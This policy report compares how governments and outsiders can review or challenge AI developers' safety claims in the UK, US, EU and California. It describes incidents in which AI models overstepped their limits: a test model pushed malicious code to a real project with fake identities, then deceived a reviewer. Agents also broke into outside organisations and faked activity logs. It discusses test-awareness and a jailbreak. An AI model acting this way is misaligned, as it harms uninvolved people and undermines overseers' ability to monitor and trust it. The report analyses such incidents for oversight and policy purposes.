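As prime minister, Rishi Sunak founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers of its own. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to selected American organisations without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute tested a new OpenAI model at about the same time, so its access depends on each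 developer's cooperation.

That access can be deep when a developer does cooperate. As a trusted testing partner, the institute can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and measure what a model could do without them. UK AISI publishes many of its results, including its finding that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tests how models behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instance.

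A developer could cite the second result in a safety case, and a critic could use the first as a defeater for a claim that a model lacks hacking skills. But the institute has not ruled on the safety case in either instance. Its staff have also promoted the use of safety cases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws on work by the institute's Geoffrey Irving to suggest that developers submit a safety case before a large training run.

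Developers may voluntarily submit models before release to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes CAISI's $15 million budget as too small for reliable, systematic assessment. In August the White House reviewed a testing framework with four leading companies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit advanced models up to 30 days before release and includes a classified threshold. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the rules. Independent researchers therefore cannot check whether a particular model should have been tested.

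Both institutes are reviewers. Neither can demand access to a model or stop its release, and developers do not have to consult them before deciding, so they make no rulings that anyone could appeal. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers.

The US government can stop a release by other means. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton points out that the directive did not follow from any systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

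The halt changed a release, but not because of CAISI's findings. If the law had made CAISI an adviser, officials would have had to ask it whether the same trick worked on comparable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They could still have acted against its advice, but they would have known the answer. Sexton doubts that the government would have treated OpenAI the same way, and outsiders cannot tell without published reasons.

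### An incident in the institute's own test

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find protected data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, discloses that in ten of these runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

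In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake identities to press for the code's approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a human reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

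The institute had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Its instructions did not tell the models to leave real people alone. Some instructions also wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But it says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

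The institute was involved in the incident, so its own conduct was part of what needed explaining. This matters if a critic uses the incident to challenge a safety case, for example by citing it against Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be severely misaligned. Anthropic could reply that the test, not the model's aims, produced the behaviour. Nobody could assess this undercutting argument without also assessing the institute's work. OpenAI made a similar argument in response to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressing that the safeguards were reduced and the conditions unlike ordinary use.

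The institute looks better if the model was at fault, and the developer looks better if the test was, so each one's statements are most credible when they count against itself. The institute admitted its mistakes within about a week of finding the problem. Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software index.

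On 23 October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI published its own investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved far better, but they disagreed about why the newer models had improved. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models had behaved better because they recognised the test. A developer that wants to cite the improvement in a safety case would need to settle this first.

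The technical report behind the institute's investigation makes it harder to blame the test alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

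Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. They were investigating their own employer's incident, and their advice could be seen as protecting the value of the institute's tests. However, another team with access to the model could repeat the experiments, so readers do not have to take the researchers' word for the results.

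### What a compromised reviewer should do

The institute was still a good source of evidence, because it had the records of every run and disclosed facts that embarrassed it. It was less well placed to judge how much of the problem was due to the model and how much to the test.

How a government institute should handle its own part in the events under review depends on its role. A reviewer can publish an account of its part and let others examine the records, because readers are free to discount its conclusions. An adviser should also leave the question of blame out of its recommendation or have someone else answer it. An adjudicator should withdraw from the case, because the parties cannot discount a ruling that binds them, and a developer would have good reason to complain if the body that misconfigured a test also ruled on what the test showed.

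The institute said in August it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR is independent of the institute, but it relies on Anthropic for much of its access to models. A reviewer with no ongoing relationship with either would be better for a dispute between the institute and Anthropic, if one with enough expertise exists.

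Testers also influence the facts in dispute through routine choices about how to run a test. In the virology dispute, the specialists gave the model no tools, which affected its score. If a government institute had run the test, anyone disputing the score would have been disputing the institute's work. An institute that both ran tests and made rulings would have to judge challenges to its own work in nearly every case.

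### The White House accord

US policy in late 2026 relies mainly on promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary. The accord set no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

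| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| The end of 2026 | To set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| The end of January 2027 | To bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force, and to try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The companies have set a date for hiring an auditor but no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, then release several models before the auditor's first report. The auditor would be a reviewer, with whatever access the contract allows. If the board committee had to consider the auditor's findings before each release, the auditor would become an adviser, but the published commitments do not require this.

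The task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, has also told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports would help the officials who read them, but they would help outsiders find defeaters only if the government published them.

### Proposals to give government the decision

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in Congress, in July 2026. Under the bill, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims and procedures. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

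Under this arrangement the verifier can start the process, but the Secretary decides. Sexton's main complaint is that nobody has to consider whether to block a model before it reaches the public. The Act would create an emergency power to stop a release, which would go ahead unless someone used that power. People who want to stop a release would therefore have to find an imminent danger, which reverses the usual burden in a safety case.

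Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court would adjudicate, and an institute such as CAISI could at most supply evidence. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that this set an enormously high bar for the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better but defended its overall record.

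If nobody yet knew whether the virology model could help a novice, the government would probably lose under Anthropic's draft, because it would have shown only that the danger was possible. The word "imminent" makes the government's task even harder, because a dangerous ability can exist for months before anyone uses it. The government might have no evidence of a planned attack until it was too late to recall the model.

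There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government that can halt a product without proving anything can punish a company it dislikes. The Fable 5 directive shows that this is a realistic worry. A court would make officials state their evidence and let the developer answer it. But these protections do not require such a high standard of proof. The court could ask the government to show a serious unanswered doubt about the safety case, and then require the developer to resolve it.

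*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards and examine each large developer against them. If the adequacy of a safeguard were in dispute, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved, which puts the burden on the developer in ordinary cases.

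Senior officials could issue an emergency order to address dangers that the standards had not anticipated. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited hearing, though only for a fixed period if the court failed to rule. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. In American administrative law, this phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the conclusion, which can be less than proof that the conclusion is more likely true than false. The government would still have a burden of proof, but a lighter one.

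Proposals for mandatory vetting go further by requiring a decision before every major release. Belfield suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually authorise deployment based on independent tests. If the tests did not demonstrate acceptable safety, regulators could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Sexton wants either CAISI or licensed verifiers to answer "Is this model safe to release?" and would not allow a model that fails to be released to the public. In the memo, Sexton asks that decisions be temporary and reversible where possible, but does not set out an appeals process.

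| Proposal | Who decides | Who has the burden | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Whoever wants to stop the model | The developer, in federal court, unless the Act provides otherwise |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court | The government | Either side, under ordinary court rules |
| ARI's emergency order | Officials for 72 hours, then a court | The government | Either side, through the normal appeals process |
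| Sexton's mandatory vetting | CAISI or a licensed verifier | In effect the developer, because a model that fails stays unreleased | Not specified |

The table's last column leaves out the public. A developer can usually ask an American court to overturn an order that stops its product. A researcher who thinks the government should have issued such an order is much less likely to succeed in court, because courts generally let agencies decide when to enforce the law. A judge would therefore probably review a wrong decision to block a model, but might not review a wrong decision to do nothing. Mandatory vetting would reduce this imbalance because it would produce a decision in every case, but the law would also have to let people other than the developer challenge an approval.

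### One body or several

An institute that tests models could also advise on their release and make the decision. One advantage is that the people who ran the tests know the weaknesses that a written summary leaves out, and officials could not decide without them. A body that controlled release could also insist on getting the model, so a developer could not bypass it as Anthropic bypassed the UK institute. Sexton adds that a government agency can use classified information about threats more easily than a private verifier.

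But such a body would judge its own tests, the problem that the July incident exposed. Giving advice creates a similar problem. If an institute tells a developer in March that a set of filters looks adequate, it may be reluctant to find them inadequate in June. Developers might also become more guarded. A company that now lets the institute switch off its filters and talks openly about what goes wrong could start treating the institute's staff as opponents in a lawsuit. It is easier to legally force a company to hand over documents than to make its engineers speak frankly.

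The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, does several of these jobs but keeps them separate. Its technical staff examine an application, but they cannot privately advise the hearing board on a case they are arguing before it. The commissioners can overturn the board's decision, and a losing party can go to a federal appeals court. The applicant must show that the reactor is safe, so the NRC can demand evidence and block a project.

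The history of US nuclear regulation also supports separating regulation from promotion. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the agency partly because people doubted that it could do both impartially. The UK institute sits in a department that also promotes the technology industry's growth. This arrangement matters less while the institute only publishes test results, but it would be a strong reason to move the institute elsewhere before giving it the power to approve a release.

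The comparison is weaker in two respects. The NRC mainly checks analyses that the applicant has produced, while an AI institute runs many of the decisive tests itself and so must defend more of its own work. The NRC's target of about a year for most contested cases is also slow for AI developers, who release new models every few months. Sexton warns that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Developers could tolerate a slow procedure only if they could release a model in stages, for instance first to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, as Sexton suggests.

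ARI's plan would need to separate examination from adjudication more than it does. In its second phase, the government and a private verifier would both examine each developer, and the government would rule on any discrepancy between the two examiners. The government could therefore be judging whether its own examiners or the private ones were right. A board within the regulator that took no part in the examination could make that ruling instead.

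This separation costs money, because the agency needs one team to run and defend the tests and another that understands them well enough to reject them. CAISI would struggle to staff both teams on $15 million a year. Sexton asks Congress for at least $100 million.

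## Challenging a safety claim under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Office is an adjudicator because it has the powers that the British and American institutes lack. It can demand evidence, keep a model off the market and fine the developer, who can appeal to the EU courts. The office is part of the European Commission, which holds most of these powers in law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026).

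The EU amended the Act just before that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI* summarises the changes, most of which took effect on 27 July. They postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and give the AI Office new enforcement powers, but the summary lists no change to the articles on challenging a model's safety.

### What the developer must argue, and to whom

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

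The Act does not mention safety cases. The nearest equivalent comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies with the law by other adequate means.

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. This report is effectively a safety case, because signatories must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including how much margin for error they have allowed, and explain how they decided to proceed. They must also include any reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none.

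Signatories must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. These are defeaters that the developer accepts in advance. For the virology model discussed earlier, one such condition might be a score above 50 per cent when it has web search.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer that submits an interim version can take up to 15 more working days. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer still decides whether to accept its own safety case, and that decision stands unless the Commission intervenes.

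A signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, new tools or training that change what the model can do, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and evidence that the original assessment was wrong. If the signatory plans the change itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

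The AI Office sees the full report, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can leave commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken its safeguards, out of the summary. The summary need not include the list of conditions either, so a critic may find evidence that one of them has been met without knowing that the developer had agreed it would matter.

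### Who can bring a challenge

Four channels are open to people outside the Commission:

| Channel | Who may use it | What they must show | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | A business that builds its own AI system on the model | The facts, the rule at issue and why the developer broke it | The Commission examines the complaint but need not open proceedings |
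| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the test for systemic risk | The Commission may investigate |
| Complaint to a national authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision |
| Whistleblower report (Article 87) | People who learned of a breach through their work | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Protection from retaliation |

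Downstream businesses have the strongest position. If their complaint leads to proceedings that could end in a fine, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to let them comment before it closes the matter. But a business that relies on a model may not want to complain about its supplier. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves to the Commission, which promises to treat complaints confidentially.

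The scientific panel advises the AI Office, and the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to it. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces the rule that an alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, so a member who suspects a danger has to persuade 30 colleagues if all 60 seats are filled. Only a third of the members need to authorise a request for information, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. That may be the more practical first step, though the Commission decides whether to pass the request on to the developer.

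Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authorities that supervise AI systems, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, but only the Commission can enforce the duties that apply to the underlying model. The AI Office has a complaints form for the systems it supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* tells people not to use this form for complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the developer's duties to assess and reduce risk. A member of the public can therefore complain formally about a product but not about the safety case for the model inside it.

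Article 87 extends the EU's general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. That law protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a failed test that a developer left out of its Model Report, but might struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

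### How the Commission decides

The Commission can act without a complaint, and it normally begins with a request for information under Article 91. It can fine the developer for refusing or giving misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The European Commission's procedural rules allow it to ask for the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. This can give the Commission deeper access than any evaluator has by agreement. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which would stop the developer from preparing its defence around their tests.

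The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, which works with several developers, although such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer may object to the Commission's choice.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order new safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This shifts the burden of proof to the Commission. The developer has to justify its claim in the Model Report that the risk is acceptable, but the Commission needs its own evidence before it can demand better filters. If nobody knows whether the virology model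 could help a novice, the Commission might do better to argue that the developer failed in its duty to assess the risk.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law.

Many disputes may end in a settlement. The Commission can discuss its concerns with the developer, who may offer to add safeguards. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that there are no grounds for further action. This may fix the problem quickly, but nobody has to ask the original challenger whether the safeguards resolve the objection.

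The developer has extensive rights. Article 94 entitles it to reasons for any measure and to a hearing beforehand, except in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can then see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers.

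Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. They can also annul the Commission's other decisions, but they generally check whether the Commission got the facts, the law and the procedure right, and leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. A judge would probably not reassess how well the virology model performs. This limit on review matters because the Commission both investigates and decides, with no separate hearing board like the one in American nuclear licensing.

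The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

### A researcher without a contract

Suppose a developer releases the virology model in the EU and publishes a summary of its Model Report. The summary gives the score of 30 per cent but doesn't explain how the specialists ran the test. A researcher in Lisbon who has no contract with the developer reads transcripts that an evaluator has published. They show that the model solved 11 of 20 problems (55 per cent) when it had web search, which the released version also has. The developer's threshold is 50 per cent. Twenty problems are too few to settle the question, but the researcher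 has found a specific defeater.

The researcher first writes to the developer. The code requires the developer to update its Model Report if the evidence suggests that the risk assessment is wrong. However, the developer judges whether the evidence is good enough and does not have to reply to the researcher. Signatories must also offer some independent evaluators free access to their models, and promise not to retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. The researcher could apply for this access, but the developer sets the criteria and chooses among the applicants.

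Next, the researcher complains to the Portuguese authority under Article 85. The authority cannot rule on the developer's duties for the model. It could ask the Commission to use its powers, but the researcher cannot force the authority to ask. The AI Office's complaints form does not cover the subject, and the researcher cannot use the whistleblower tool because they have no professional connection to the developer.

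The researcher might try to qualify as a downstream provider by building a small tool on the model, but this would probably fail. Using the developer's programming interface means accepting a contract, and the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that sells laboratory software built on the model could complain instead, if the researcher can find a willing one.

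Two informal routes remain. The researcher can send the transcripts to members of the scientific panel, who may use information they gather themselves but do not have to look at what they are sent. The researcher can also write directly to the AI Office. EU citizens have a treaty right to an answer when they write to the Commission, but an acknowledgement would probably satisfy that right. The office may not have time for much more, since The Next Web reported that its enforcement unit had 36 people when the new powers began.

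Suppose the AI Office reads the letter and asks the developer about web search. The developer replies that a novice would not know how to use it well. The office runs its own evaluation, the model scores 52 per cent, and the developer offers to filter virology questions. The Commission makes this commitment binding and takes no further action.

The researcher's objection has changed the outcome, but the researcher has no right to be heard about the filters, even though they may know a way around them. The researcher also cannot see the file, although the developer's outside experts might have read the researcher's letter if the case had reached preliminary findings. A court challenge would almost certainly fail, because someone challenging a decision addressed to another party normally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. The researcher could complain to the European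 Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman deals with poor administration and cannot overrule the Commission.

Without changing the Act, the Commission could publish an address for submitting technical evidence about models and promise a reasoned answer to anyone who identifies a specific defeater. Limiting the promise to specific defeaters would spare the office from answering every general complaint about AI.

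### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

It then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

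The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, reports that the panel contributed questions to these requests. The Commission asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security as a result. The publication does not mention a qualified alert, so the panel seems to have influenced the inquiries without using its main formal power.

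People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so it is not yet clear from the inquiries whether an outsider's challenge could start one.

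### Whether testing is exempt

The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The text of the July amendments to the Act leaves the exemption unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026).

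The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. An agent that breaks out of a simulation and reaches the internet does not fit this definition well, because nobody meant to test it in the real world.

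The Commission has better arguments. One is that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it does not cover later tests of the same model. Another is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, wording that would mean little if the law did not apply to anything that happened during development. The companies could answer that this duty begins at release and then covers dangers left over from development, such as a hidden flaw from training.

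The Commission could also use the tests as evidence about models already on sale, without punishing the tests themselves. An escape during testing may show that a developer has underestimated the risk of losing control of a similar model that the public can use. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason to update the Model Report. The Commission could therefore ask whether each company reconsidered its safety case in time, even if the exemption protects the test. Its question about changes to the companies' risk assessments fits this approach. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested, more ambitiously, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to address the exemption directly.

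## Challenging a safety claim under California law

California requires developers of frontier models to publish information about safety, and the state's Attorney General can sue those who mislead the public or break their own rules. No state official has to approve a model before its release. The requirements come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that, according to the news site Mission Local, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

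*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the new law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The law gives outsiders little role in these checks.

### What developers must publish and file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

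The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

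| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, covering danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors | Large developers | The public | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report, to which large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments | All frontier developers | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified model comes out |
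| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

None of these documents has to be a safety case. The transparency report comes closest, but the developer only has to summarise its assessments and their results, not argue that the risk is acceptable. The Act also sets no limit on the risk.

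Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the redacted and full versions long after the release.

### False statements and broken promises

The Act forbids frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

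Suppose the developer of the virology model announces that the model cannot give a novice serious help, and cites the score of 30 per cent. If the developer already knew that the model scored 55 per cent with web search, the announcement was probably misleading. If it had never tested the model with web search, it could plead good faith, and the court would have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have run that test. The developer could point out that its competitors had not run it either. It could also have avoided most of the legal risk by saying only "we found no evidence of serious help", which is much harder to prove false than "the model cannot help".

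Large developers must also comply with their own published frameworks. The good-faith exception does not apply to this duty, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework can still break the law, though a court might reduce the penalty. The duty helps challengers because they can argue from the framework's text without proving that a model is dangerous. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. The Act allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, which seems to let a developer weaken a threshold, release a model and publish the change afterwards.

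### Who can act on a breach

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as large, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas an EU fine can reach 3 per cent. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its model breaks the Act but faces no penalty under it.

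The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. It may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. From January 2027 it will produce an anonymized annual summary of the reports. Outsiders cannot obtain the reports themselves under California's public records law.

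Employees have the strongest rights if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the company's response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

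Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer in another department who discovers a failed test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The Act also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. These provisions would therefore not protect an employee who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers.

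Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office may review their reports but does not have to. The researcher in Lisbon who found the web search transcripts could not properly use the portal, because a flaw in a safety argument is not a critical safety incident. The researcher could instead write to the Attorney General or to the developer, which must give the public a way to contact it, but neither would have to reply.

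### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's incident rules, according to Mission Local. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

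Under the California law, a model's deception of its developer can count as an incident even if it causes no harm. The model must have deceived the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The text leaves room for a critic to argue that a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, and that the exclusion therefore does not apply.

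The office may have had good reasons to read the Act differently, but a critic cannot appeal its reading. The Attorney General could still sue OpenAI for failing to report the hack and let a court interpret the Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

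The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came within weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first release to count as high-risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's risk levels and safeguards.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the group, the framework required special safeguards for a model at this level to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

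OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

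The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who also criticised Anthropic's draft bill, did not find the wording ambiguous.

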